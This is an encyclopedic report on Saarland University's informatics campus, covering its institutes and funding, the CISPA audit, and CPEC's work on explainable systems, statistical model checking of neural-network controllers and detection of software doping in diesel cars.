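# Saarland University and the Saarland Informatics Campus as an AI research center

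## The institutes, their funding, and the doctoral schools and ELLIS unit that link them

Saarland University is a public university in Saarbrücken, the capital of the German state of Saarland, on the French border. It has about 17,000 students and 280 professors, and its subjects include medicine, law, economics, the humanities, the sciences and engineering. Computer science, now one of its three core research areas, began there in 1969, when the state government offered the mathematician Günter Hotz a chair in applied mathematics and informatics. Since 1988, research institutes with their own budgets have opened around the department, and the whole site is now called the Saarland Informatics Campus (SIC).

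Several of its projects investigate how people can understand and control software that makes decisions. The Center for Perspicuous Computing studies software that can explain its behaviour. The computer scientist Holger Hermanns has moved from work on diesel emission tests to human oversight of AI. The Explainable Intelligent Systems project, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, examines what explanations are for.

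### A state-funded department and its neighbours

The state of Saarland pays for the university's computer science department, but most other researchers on the site have a different employer. An English overview describes the department as the nucleus of the campus and the surrounding institutes as legally independent, with senior researchers who all also belong to the department (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2025). This shared membership probably does more to connect the institutes than their proximity. According to a German overview dated 27 July 2026, three of the department's 35 university professors are also directors at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Ten more people, all from the two Max Planck institutes, hold honorary professorships that give them equal standing in the university (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2026).

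The department gets most of its income from outside grants and contracts. These brought in 23.5 million euros in 2017, only 1.3 million of it from industry. The basic state budget is 6.3 million euros a year, about 85% of it for staff. In the 2018 ranking by CHE, a German higher-education think tank, the department's outside funding was 261,900 euros per researcher per year, against an average of 98,700. Because grants end on fixed dates, the department has to keep winning new ones to keep its staff.

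Six neighbouring organisations matter most for AI. Their founding dates and funders, given below, come mainly from the two overviews. The descriptions of their work come from the Saarland Informatics Campus' *Departments and Research Institutes* and Saarland University's *Independent research institutes on campus*.

| Institute | Since | Who pays | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKI | 1988 | Public grants (EU, federal ministries, German states, German Research Foundation) and industry contracts | Applied AI, from methods to prototypes and products |
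| Max Planck Institute for Informatics | 1990 | Max Planck Society | Computer vision, graphics and machine learning, with the algorithms and logic beneath them |
| Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | 2004 | Max Planck Society | Reliable and secure software systems, and how they interact with society |
| Center for Bioinformatics | 2000 or 2001 | No separate funder named in the campus overviews | Statistical learning on genetic and medical data |
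| VIA research center | 2022 | Google, in partnership with the Max Planck Institute for Informatics | Vision, graphics and human–machine interaction |
| CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Left the university from 2018 | Federal government and Saarland | Cybersecurity and trustworthy AI |

The institutes operate under quite different conditions. DFKI is a non-profit partnership of public and private shareholders that gets most of its income from individual projects. Across all its German sites, it has about 580 employees and more than 450 student assistants working on over 250 projects. An international advisory board reviews the publicly funded projects twice a year. The Max Planck institutes do basic research. The SIC counts the Center for Bioinformatics among the independent institutes, but Saarland University leaves it off its own list of them, which suggests that it is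 closer to the university than DFKI is.

Intel ran a visual computing institute on the campus from 2009 to 2019. Google followed in 2022 with the Saarbrücken Research Center for Visual Computing, Interaction and Artificial Intelligence (VIA), led by Christian Theobalt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Google plans to increase the center's funding in stages. The car-parts maker ZF set up a technology center for AI and security in 2019, with DFKI and CISPA as partners. Germany's cybersecurity authority, the Federal Office for Information Security, has had a branch in Saarbrücken since 2021, where staff study attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

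### Size and rank

Campus documents mix old and new counts. In July 2026 the SIC reported about 2,600 students and 1,100 researchers, more than 550 of them doctoral candidates. The student figure comes from a 2019 headcount and excludes 299 business informatics students. In May 2025 the SIC had reported over 2,800 students, over 900 researchers and 540 doctoral candidates, the last being the figure that changed least between the two reports. The campus is unlikely to have gained 200 researchers between those dates, because the May 2025 text was already partly out of date and described a building due in 2023 as still to come.

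The SIC also reports that it ranks second in Europe for research output, behind ETH Zurich, and 19th among 456 institutions worldwide. It calculated these ranks itself from papers published in the last ten years, using the data and algorithm of CSRankings, an open-source ranking of computer science institutions that counts papers at the field's leading conferences. CSRankings lists each institution separately, but the SIC pooled everyone at the university and the campus institutes who has the right to supervise doctorates at Saarland University.

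Paper counts rise with the number of people included, so pooling several institutes lifts Saarbrücken's rank. The SIC mentions no similar pooling for its rivals, many of which also have research institutes next door. The result is a fair measure of how much top-level computer science comes out of one site in Saarbrücken, but it does not make Saarland University the second-best computer science department in Europe. The ranks are the same in both overviews, so the calculation dates from May 2025 or earlier. By the same method, the site ranks first in Europe in computer vision, computer security, and measurement and performance evaluation, and its lead in security is probably due in large part to CISPA.

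### CISPA: next door, and on its way out of town

CISPA developed within the university. In January 2018 the software engineering professor Andreas Zeller announced on his blog that the center was about to separate from the university and join the Helmholtz Association, the German organisation of large, federally funded research centers. He wrote that it would have base funding for 500 researchers. Zeller moved with the center. In its accounts for 2025, CISPA reported 54.4 million euros in federal grants, more than eight times the department's basic budget.

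CISPA is best understood as a neighbour of the SIC that shares many of its people. The SIC included it in the English overview of May 2025 but not in the German list of partners of July 2026. CISPA almost certainly did not leave the campus between those dates, because the 2025 overview is an exception to how the institutes were already being listed. The SIC had left CISPA off its standard list of institutes in September 2020, in the press release *Saarbrücken becomes part of the European network ELLIS for research on AI* (2020). Saarland University's *Research Training Group is forging new paths in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in May of that year, also omits CISPA from the list and mentions it as a "nearby" project partner.

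CISPA is linked to the university mainly through shared staff. Four of the department's 35 professors, including Zeller, are on leave to do research at CISPA, and five more CISPA researchers hold honorary professorships in computer science. Zeller kept the title of professor and a reduced teaching load after the move. As members of the department, CISPA's senior staff also take part in doctoral training, and CISPA participates in two of the joint AI programmes described below.

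CISPA plans to move all its Saarland staff to a new research campus in the nearby town of St. Ingbert, which will put it further from the other institutes. Its *Locations* page still lists a main building at the university's east entrance and four more sites in St. Ingbert. The state is providing up to 350 million euros for the new campus, and CISPA's *A milestone for Saarland* (2025) explains that a federal–state agreement of December 2024 also covers funding for its construction and operation. At the foundation stone ceremony on 30 April 2026, CISPA (2026) reported 725 staff, with room to grow beyond 1,000, and set completion for the end of 2028. It has said only that the move will happen "in a few years", so 2029 looks like a realistic guess. CISPA expects the campus and an adjoining quarter for start-ups and technology companies to hold more than 1,600 people in total.

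CISPA set that timetable before a crisis over research security. According to a paper of the German parliament (Bundestag), CISPA's shareholders ordered an outside audit on 22 June 2026, after press reports, and released the founding director, Michael Backes, from operational duties. CISPA was accused of neglecting security in projects with China, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026). The auditors' report is confidential, but *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) summarises the main results, which are public. The auditors found failings in both research security and management. They concluded that security-relevant findings could have leaked at any time, but could not confirm that any had.

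Backes left the center, the regional paper Rhein-Zeitung reported on 24 September in *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026). He replied publicly that exchanging information within deliberate scientific collaborations is the main aim of science and does not breach anything. This defence has some force for open basic research but is weaker for a center that studies security and whose results may have military uses. The federal government and Saarland are now reorganising CISPA, and Markus Weißkopf of the trade publication Research.Table expects power to shift from its management to its shareholders, in practice politicians. CISPA, the university's neighbour and formerly one of its own centers, is likely to become more of a government institute.

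### How the institutes train doctoral candidates together

A doctoral candidate in Saarbrücken may work at a Max Planck institute or at DFKI and still take a degree from Saarland University. The university awards the doctorate, and the supervisor needs the right to supervise there, which researchers at the institutes can hold as well as the university's own professors. The SIC describes the training of its 400 doctoral candidates in computer science as a joint task of all the professors. (The higher figure of 550 covers the whole campus, including mathematics and linguistics.)

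All applicants go through one assessment procedure, so the institutes don't have to run their own admissions. A selection committee checks each foreign degree individually. Candidates with an excellent bachelor's degree can start without a master's and follow a structured programme with courses, coaching and financial support. The shared arrangement also gives students who join one group access to the research of all the others.

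Two schools do most of the recruiting. The Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science started in 2007 with money from the Excellence Initiative, a competition in which the federal and state governments gave extra funds to selected universities. The International Max Planck Research School on Trustworthy Computing replaced a more general Max Planck school for computer science in 2020, which had run since 2011. ELIZA, the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Learning and Intelligent Systems, followed in 2022, and the SIC counts it among its larger joint initiatives.

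The SIC reports an average of about 40 doctorates a year. With 400 candidates, that would imply an implausible ten years per doctorate. The average probably includes years when the schools were much smaller, since the SIC reports 100 doctorates for 2016/2017 alone. The later careers of graduates and younger staff may be a better sign of quality. Since 2007, more than 200 alumni have taken up professorships, over half of them abroad.

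### Joint research programmes and the neuroexplicit training group

From 2007 to 2019 the university and the institutes also had a large research grant from the same competition, a Cluster of Excellence on "Multimodal Computing and Interaction". The SIC's list of current initiatives includes no new cluster, and joint research now takes place through several separate programmes.

The most important are collaborative research centres (CRCs), large university research programmes that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds in four-year periods for up to twelve years. A CRC shared by universities at different sites is called a CRC/Transregio. Saarbrücken has three CRCs. The oldest, on how densely speakers pack information into language, started in 2014 and so reaches the twelve-year limit in 2026. Another, which Saarland University shares with Kaiserslautern and Aachen, has developed symbolic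 computing tools for mathematics since 2017. The third, the Center for Perspicuous Computing, is shared with TU Dresden and started in 2019. DFKI's Center for European Research on Trusted AI (CERTAIN) has operated since 2023, outside the DFG's programmes.

The DFG also funds research training groups, which centre on doctoral candidates and can run for up to nine years. In 2023 it granted Saarbrücken one on "Neuroexplicit Models of Language, Vision, and Action", with about 7.5 million euros over five years for 24 doctoral positions and one experienced researcher. It is one of the few programmes that bring together three university departments (computer science, mathematics, and language science and technology), DFKI, both Max Planck institutes and CISPA.

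Neuroexplicit models combine two older kinds of AI: explicit, or symbolic, AI and neural networks. In explicit AI, people write down rules and facts, and the program reasons with them. The program is easy to inspect, but nobody can write enough rules for a complicated world. A neural network instead learns patterns from large amounts of data, and is often too complex for anyone to explain its behavior. In a neuroexplicit model, people supply what they already know, or use it to break the task into easier parts, and the network learns the rest from data.

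The group's spokesperson, the computational linguist Alexander Koller, explained the idea using the example of a self-driving car. Developers would first give the car the traffic rules, formulas such as the one for braking distance on a wet road, and knowledge of how objects look in different light and how pedestrians usually behave. Only then would they train it on data.

In its simplest textbook form, a car's braking distance is *d* = *v*² / (2*μg*), where *v* is the car's speed, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h with a coefficient of 0.8, which is plausible for dry asphalt, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. If rain halves the friction, it needs about 25. A network without the formula would have to infer this relation from many examples of braking at different speeds and in all weathers, and might still get it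 wrong at speeds that were rare in those examples. With the formula built in, the network has less to learn. It might, for example, only need to estimate from the camera image how slippery the road is. If the car brakes too late, engineers can also check the two parts separately to see whether the friction estimate was wrong or the formula didn't fit the situation.

Koller expected this to help developers better understand what a system knows and how it came to know it, and to reduce the training data the system needs. Both gains are plausible, but they were reasons for the grant, not findings. People can inspect the formula in the car, but the network that estimates the friction is as opaque as any other, so how much a neuroexplicit model helps depends on how much of the task people can write down. They can write down much of the braking task, but it is much less obvious that they can do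 the same for language, one of the group's three areas along with vision and action.

The group's doctoral candidates must also take "Ethics for Nerds", a Saarbrücken lecture course that won a national teaching award, the Hochschulperle ("university pearl"). Koller justified the requirement by citing the scale of the risks from AI. The requirement is modest but unusual, since technical doctoral candidates can often finish a degree without studying ethics.

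### The ELLIS unit

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network that machine-learning researchers set up without a national or European government behind it. They wanted to keep top research in Europe and build a counterweight to the United States and China. After a call for proposals in 2019 and peer review, ELLIS established 17 research sites, which it calls units. The one in Saarbrücken started on 1 September 2020 as SAM, short for Saarbrücken Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning.

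Six scientists made the successful application. Bernt Schiele, who became the unit's chair, and Theobalt came from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi came from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Mario Fritz from CISPA, and Isabel Valera from the university. Valera was the only one whose main post was in the state-funded department. DFKI, the campus's oldest and most applied AI institute, is not a member of the unit.

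According to ELLIS's *Unit Saarbrücken* page, the unit has two objectives. The first, "Understanding, Anticipation, and Explanation", covers AI systems' ability to perceive the world through many sensors, predict what will happen and give reasons for their decisions. The second, "Privacy, Trust, and Transparency", covers what people need before they can rely on such systems. When the unit opened, the Saarland Informatics Campus linked the two by asking how an AI can make decisions that people can follow and that also meet the highest security requirements. It makes sense to pursue both objectives together because they can conflict. For instance, a detailed explanation of a decision may reveal something about the people whose data trained the system.

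The founders described a five-year research plan, which would have run until about September 2025. ELLIS still listed the Saarbrücken unit in 2026, with the same four members, but has not said on its page whether the unit was formally renewed.

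## The Center for Perspicuous Computing: software that can account for its behaviour

The Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), which Saarland University shares with TU Dresden, takes its name from "perspicuous", a formal word for something clearly expressed and easy to understand. According to CPEC's *Research*, today's software and AI systems are not perspicuous because of how engineers build them. The systems compute results and pass them on, but they have no built-in way to justify those results or show that they are plausible.

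Plenty of software writes log files and error messages, but a log usually records what happened but not why, and a neural network's log might contain little more than its inputs and outputs. CPEC wants engineers to build explanations into software from the start, so that nobody has to reconstruct them after something has gone wrong.

### From explication to explanation

CPEC's researchers distinguish between an explication, which is a formal, mathematical account of a system's behaviour, and an explanation, which a particular person can understand. According to the DFG's project record, *TRR 248*, formal methods produce the explications, and researchers in visualisation, language processing and human–computer interaction turn these into explanations.

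As CPEC's second funding period approached, the International Center for Computational Logic at TU Dresden, whose members work in CPEC, gave the example of a system that reaches its results by logical inference (ICCL, 2022). A proof tree can serve as the explication, showing which facts and rules led to the conclusion. Even if every step is correct, the tree can be so large that a person no longer recognises any pattern in it.

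Starting from an explication ties the explanation to what the system actually computed, whereas an explanation composed afterwards may be plausible but wrong. Somebody still has to decide what to leave out, though, and a short explanation can mislead even if every part of it is true.

CPEC wants systems to provide accounts at design time, run time and inspection time. For example, engineers at a company that delivers parcels by drone may want to know at design time whether the flight software could ever steer a drone into an airport's no-fly zone. A verification tool might find a sequence of 400 states that ends inside the zone. This sequence is the explication, and an animated flight path with the wrong turn highlighted could be the explanation.

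At run time, a drone might leave its planned route, giving a supervisor who is watching twenty drones a few seconds to decide whether to take over. The explication might list every constraint the planned route would have violated, but the supervisor needs only one line of it, perhaps that a headwind has drained the battery and the drone is flying to the nearest landing site.

Inspection time comes after a malfunction, or when engineers want to improve the system. If the drone hits a mast, investigators have weeks to read the records, but they need to establish a cause. They might ask whether the drone would still have crashed with a working altitude sensor. CPEC also wants to use the answers in the next design.

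### Projects, partners and money

CPEC has 14 research projects in three groups. The Analyse and Explicate group has three projects and develops the formal accounts. In one, Franz Baader, Stefan Borgwardt and colleagues describe a machine and its surroundings using description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts and background knowledge. In the second funding period they turned to description logics with arithmetic. For the drone, this might mean reasoning about numbers, such as battery charge and distance, as well as yes-or-no facts.

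The Construct group has five projects on how to build perspicuous systems. Maria Christakis, Jörg Hoffmann and Isabel Valera lead one on neural networks that choose actions in real time. The Explain and Interact group has six projects on the people who use or inspect the systems. Vera Demberg, Anna Maria Feit and Hoffmann study how an automated system should pass information to its human supervisors, for example in a drone control center. Another project in the group designs safe ways for a vehicle or aircraft to hand control back to a person.

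The balance between the groups has shifted towards people. The five projects that ended with the first funding period all dealt with analysing, supervising or monitoring systems. The DFG lists psychological research and regulators' demands among the areas where CPEC is expanding.

In the second period, Saarland University and TU Dresden partnered with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, CISPA, TU Wien and the University of Freiburg. CPEC then had about 80 researchers, 50 of them doctoral candidates. Holger Hermanns of Saarland University was spokesperson until December 2024. Raimund Dachselt, professor of multimedia technology at TU Dresden and previously co-spokesperson, took over in January 2025.

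The DFG granted about 13 million euros for 2023 to 2026, of which eight million went to Saarland and five million to Dresden. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount* puts the total since 2019 at almost 25 million, so the first grant must have been a little under 12 million. On 26 November 2026 the partners announced a third grant, again of about 13 million euros, for 2027 to 2030. This will bring the total to about 38 million euros by the time the programme reaches the DFG's twelve-year limit.

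The third period puts more weight on intervention. In TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026), Dachselt calls for built-in traceability that lets people and other systems act directly on what they learn. They should be able to see why a system reached a decision, what will follow from it and how to respond effectively. TU Dresden links this to the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Hermanns also works on this kind of oversight. The consortium now has about a hundred researchers, including psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, and has added DFKI and a group in Braunschweig as partners. TU Dresden did not announce individual projects, so it is hard to tell how much of this is new research and how much is existing work described differently.

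Some of the research may well outlast the center. In June, CPEC's *Rupak Majumdar receives ERC Advanced Grant* (2026) reported that Majumdar, who leads projects in both Analyse and Explicate and Construct, had won a European Research Council grant for formal performance analysis.

### How deep statistical model checking works

One of CPEC's methods addresses a common design-time problem, which is estimating how likely a vehicle is to crash when a trained neural network controls it. Most verification tools for neural networks check one decision at a time, but a crash often results from a series of decisions combined with bad luck. *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a 2020 computer science conference paper by Timo Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz, therefore proposed a way to test the network over whole journeys. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical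 model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) added the full technical details and a large test of how the method scales.

The method starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under chance. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a function *T*. For each state *s* and action *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the system moves to the state *s′* next. The model leaves open which action to take. The neural network fills this gap, because it returns an action π(*s*) for every state *s*. Only chance then remains, and the result is a simpler model called a Markov chain, with the transition probabilities

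*P*(*s*, *s′*) = *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*).

A network may also choose an action that the model does not allow in the current state. When this happens, Gros and colleagues send the system to a "stalled" state rather than substitute the network's next-best choice, because they want to measure the network's quality.

A computer can calculate the crash probability of a Markov chain exactly if the chain's states fit in memory, but there are often too many. Statistical model checking avoids this problem by simulating many journeys and counting how many end in a crash. The program needs to keep only the current journey in memory, and it treats the network as a black box that it calls once per step.

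The engineers must then decide how many journeys to simulate. Let *p* be the true crash probability and *q* the share of *n* simulated journeys that crash. A bound that the statistician Masashi Okamoto proved in the 1950s limits the probability that *q* exceeds *p* by *e* or more to at most exp(−2*ne*²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the total probability of an error of at least *e* is at most 2·exp(−2*ne*²). If the engineers accept a probability *d* of exceeding the allowed error, they need

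*n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²).

For an error of one percentage point (*e* = 0.01) and 95% confidence (*d* = 0.05), ln(40) is about 3.689. Dividing this by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs after rounding up. Neither the number of states nor the true crash probability appears in the formula, so 18,445 runs are enough for a toy problem and for a model with billions of states. Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples the number of runs to 73,778. Keeping the error at 0.01 and raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 26,492.

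### The Racetrack experiments

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car starts on a grid at speed zero and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver can change the horizontal and vertical speeds by at most one cell per step each, which gives nine possible actions. To imitate a slippery road, the researchers gave each action a 20% chance of failing, in which case the car keeps its speed and direction.

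Suppose the car approaches a wall at three cells per step and the driver brakes twice. Normally the car covers another three cells, two in the first step and one in the second. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both attempts fail and the car covers six. A good driver has to allow for this by slowing down early.

The networks were small, with 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The inputs included position, speed, and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. The researchers trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash. Harsher penalties taught the networks to stand still or drive in circles, and milder ones taught them to crash quickly. The rewards that worked in training therefore did not directly measure safe driving, which is a good reason to test safety separately.

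The researchers estimated the crash probability for every starting cell and coloured the map accordingly. On the smallest of three tracks, the best network's crash probability was mostly below 10%. On the other two, it exceeded 50% over significant parts of the map. In a stress test on the larger of the two ordinary tracks, the researchers raised the failure rate of actions from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. They then calculated the best result any driver could achieve under these conditions. The network matched that result only near the goal line, so the failed actions explained only part of its poor performance.

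Two other results are more useful to engineers because they show problems that the usual learning curve, which plots the average reward during training, would have hidden. On the same track, increasing the training from 70,000 to 90,000 practice drives raised the average reward slightly, but in one area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 25%. On the ring-shaped track, a network whose practice drives always began at the starting line never learned to drive the upper half. Starting the drives at random points fixed this.

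The method also worked well on larger problems. When the researchers refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per starting cell hardly rose. The time per cell grew in line with the size of the map because the journeys became longer. Checking every cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time. Half-trained networks were the most demanding to test, because a few runs were enough to judge networks that crashed almost every time or almost never.

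Some of the same researchers later built the test into training. The program pauses training at regular intervals to look for regions where the network drives badly, then concentrates further training there. According to CPEC's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, this method can significantly improve performance in rare but critical situations, which training for a high average reward tends to neglect.

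### Better statistics with fewer runs

The guarantee depends on the statistical method behind it, and many tools have used poor ones. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which was partly funded through CPEC, surveyed the programs in use. Of the ten that let users specify an allowed error for a probability, only two defaulted to a method with a proven guarantee. Results from the others could be wrong more often than stated.

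This probably affects Racetrack too. Gros and colleagues used a program called *modes*. The number of runs varied by starting cell, so the program must have determined when to stop as it went along. Its default stopping rule worked well in tests, but nobody had fully proved it correct. The Racetrack results are unlikely to be far off, since the differences on the maps are much larger than one percentage point. But an unproven rule would be a weak basis for certifying a real vehicle.

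Budde and colleagues gave *modes* a proven method that uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For the same error and confidence, the method needs at most 9,701 runs, about half of the 18,445 that Okamoto's bound requires.

The reduction in runs is far greater for rare accidents. An error of one percentage point is too large if a drone is allowed to crash at most once in 10,000 flights. Okamoto's bound would require about 184 million runs to reduce the error to 0.0001. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, about 37,000 simulated flights without a crash are enough to conclude, at the same 95% confidence, that the crash probability is at most one in 10,000. Showing that a system is a thousand times safer would still take about a thousand times as many flights.

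### Is the model faithful?

All of these guarantees apply only to the model, and real driving may differ from it. If engineers assume that a drone's motor fails once in 10,000 flights and it really fails once in 1,000, more simulation will make their results more precise but won't correct the error. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) states that the method requires a formal, executable model. Racetrack easily meets this requirement because people invented its rules. The car's exact position and speed are always known, there is no other traffic, and the weather never changes.

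Gros and colleagues acknowledge these restrictions and treat Racetrack as a starting point. They planned to add speed limits and random obstacles first, and possibly other traffic and camera-based control later. The stress test with 50% noise already addresses the restrictions in part. Engineers who are unsure about a probability can repeat the analysis with several values and see whether the result changes, though this does not help with dangers they left out of the model.

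Another answer is to learn the probabilities from observation. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, one of whom works at TU Dresden, do this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). They start from a model in which the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Their program tries out actions, estimates the probabilities and calculates bounds on the best achievable chance of reaching the goal.

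Most earlier programs of this kind had a statistical flaw. They checked the result repeatedly and stopped once it looked precise enough, which is like repeating an experiment until it gives the desired answer. Kueffner and colleagues use estimates that stay valid however often the program checks them. On standard test models, their approach needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

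This weakens the objection considerably but doesn't remove it. The program still has to be given the possible transitions, or at least a minimum probability for each. Otherwise no finite number of observations can rule out a rare event that hasn't happened yet. The program also explores unsafe states on purpose, which is harmless in a simulator but not with a real drone. The method is therefore most useful where engineers have a realistic simulator but don't know the probabilities inside it.

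### From failure rates to reasons

A crash probability of 60% shows engineers that the network is bad, but not why. The maps also show where it fails. On the ring-shaped track, the map showed that the network could not drive the upper half. To find out why, the researchers had to use the map as a clue and examine the training themselves. The first successful drive had happened to take the lower route, and the network was then rewarded for that route and stopped exploring the other.

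Researchers have since also tried to look inside the network. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines model checking with an analysis of which neurons are active together. Model checking first sorts the states by whether they have a given safety property, and the researchers then compare the network's activity across the groups. This can show which parts of a network are involved when it gets into danger. The evidence is only correlational, so engineers would still have to change those parts to see whether the behaviour improves.

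CPEC has addressed causes more directly in other projects. One, completed in the first period, aimed to develop a theory of causation for systems that involve chance. In a current project, Valera and the psychologist Markus Langer study why AI systems that learn from data act as they do. In CPEC's terms, deep statistical model checking has so far produced good explications and only the beginnings of explanations. Gros and colleagues measured how the networks drove and how much computing the analysis took, but they did not test whether engineers read the coloured maps correctly or made better decisions with them.

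The method's usefulness for large language models is also uncertain. None of CPEC's 14 project titles mentions them, although individual groups may still work on them. A language model could technically replace the small Racetrack network, because the method only needs something that returns an action for each state, but the analysis would take much longer. The Racetrack network answered in one to four milliseconds. If a language model took one second per move and a journey had 50 moves, 9,701 journeys would take more than five days for a single starting cell, unless many computers shared the work. The lack of a faithful model of the environment is a bigger obstacle, since nobody can write down the transition probabilities of an open-ended conversation or of the internet. The method is much better suited to a language model with a narrow job, such as choosing routes for the drones.

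## Holger Hermanns' work: from diesel emission tests to human oversight of AI

Holger Hermanns, co-spokesperson of CPEC, is professor of dependable systems and software at Saarland University. His background is in verifying systems that involve chance. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Passed the test of time* reports an award for a 2003 paper of his on checking random processes that can change state at any moment.

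Deep statistical model checking, which Hermanns helped to develop, needs a model of the system. The owner of a diesel car has no such model and no access to the software, and the manufacturer may not want anyone to find out what the software does. Hermanns and his colleagues began working on this problem after the diesel emissions scandal.

### Diesel cars and software doping

When the scandal broke in 2015, the European Union tested the emissions of new car models with a single laboratory procedure, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers and followed a fixed 1,180-second speed profile. Because the profile never changed, engineers could easily write software that recognised it and turned off the exhaust cleaning at other times. Manufacturers sold millions of cars with such software over more than ten years.

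*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe et al., 2017), one of Hermanns' first papers on software doping, proposed formal definitions of the term. Informally, a program is doped if its maker has hidden a function in it to serve someone's interests against those of the user or society. The software in some printers, for example, rejects compatible cartridges from other brands.

Intent is hard to prove from outside. Some iPhones repaired by unauthorised shops stopped working after a software update, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. The formal definitions therefore leave intent out and compare what a program does in similar situations.

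For cars, the most useful definition is robust cleanness. Let *i* be a standard input, such as the speed profile of the official test, and *i′* any other input. A program *S* is robustly clean if

*d*ᵢₙ(*i*, *i′*) ≤ *k*ᵢₙ implies *d*ₒᵤₜ(*S*(*i*), *S*(*i′*)) ≤ *k*ₒᵤₜ,

where *d*ᵢₙ is the distance between the two inputs and *d*ₒᵤₜ the distance between the two outputs. If a drive stays within *k*ᵢₙ of the official test, its emissions must stay within *k*ₒᵤₜ of the test result. The definition places no limits on drives that differ more.

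D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy emission controller. The throttle position *x* ranges up to 2, but the official test only covers positions up to 1. An honest controller injects *x*² units of cleaning fluid, and the car emits *x*/2 units of nitrogen oxides (NOx). A doped controller does the same up to position 1, but beyond that it injects only *x* units, so emissions rise to *x*²/2. At position 1 both cars emit 0.5. At position 2 the honest car emits 1 and the doped car 2. With *k*ᵢₙ = 2 and *k*ₒᵤₜ = 1, the honest controller passes because its emissions rise by only 0.5, while the doped one fails because its emissions rise by 1.5, which is more than *k*ₒᵤₜ allows.

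A fixed threshold can miss smaller deviations, so the paper also has a functional version, in which the permitted change in output depends on the change in input:

*d*ₒᵤₜ(*S*(*i*), *S*(*i′*)) ≤ *f*(*d*ᵢₙ(*i*, *i′*)).

With *f*(*d*) = *d*/2, the honest controller still passes. The doped one now fails as early as position 1.2, where it emits 0.72. That is 0.22 more than at position 1, and the limit is only *f*(0.2) = 0.1.

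A real car's emissions vary from run to run, so the full definition requires every possible output of one drive to have a close match among the possible outputs of the other, and vice versa. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) point out in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* that testers can check only half of this. They can catch a car producing an output that it should not, but no finite number of tests can show that a car will never produce an output that it should. A car can therefore pass every test and still be doped, although a failed test is evidence of doping.

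### Emission tests for car owners

The EU has since added Real Driving Emissions (RDE) tests on public roads. An official test requires a portable measuring device that costs about 250,000 euros. But many cars have their own NOx sensor behind the exhaust cleaning system and transmit its readings through a diagnostic port. A Bluetooth adapter for this port costs about 10 euros. *RTLola on Board* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2021) presents LolaDrives, an Android app that uses these readings to let car owners run an RDE test themselves.

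The app uses RTLola, a language for monitoring a system while it runs. An RTLola specification names the incoming data streams, such as speed and acceleration, and defines how to calculate new streams from them. It also contains trigger conditions, which prompt a warning when the data meet them.

One rule excludes aggressive driving on country roads. The monitor multiplies speed by acceleration at each moment and finds the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of the results exceed. This value may be at most 0.136*v* + 14.44, where *v* is the average speed in km/h. At an average of 75 km/h, the limit is 24.64 m²/s³. For a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s), accelerating by 1 m/s² gives a result of 20 and accelerating by 1.5 m/s² gives 30, so a driver who does the latter too often invalidates the test. The app doesn't show car owners the formula, only how far they have met each condition,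 including a total driving time of 90 to 120 minutes.

The researchers tried the app on two drives in a diesel Audi A6, which had a road limit of 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. On the first drive, the app reported 214 mg/km, 27% over the limit. The car emitted 137 mg/km in town, 241 on the motorway and 305 on country roads. On the second drive, it emitted only 99 mg/km, but the app correctly rejected the test because the driving was too aggressive. A single trip is therefore weak evidence about a car's emissions, since the more aggressive drive produced less than half as much NOx.

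Biewer and colleagues treat the app's results only as indicators in a legal sense, because the sensors are uncalibrated and their precision is unknown. A more basic weakness is that the readings come from the manufacturer's own electronics, so a manufacturer willing to cheat in the official test could in principle falsify them too.

### Searching for a drive that exposes a car

Testers can alter a 20-minute speed profile in countless ways, and trying them all on rollers would be far too expensive. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to search for a profile that might reveal software doping. They drew on LolaDrives recordings of two trips in an Audi A6 registered in 2020, which had already failed a road test, and three trips in its 2021 successor. Their program predicts a car's emissions at any speed and acceleration by averaging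 the readings at similar values.

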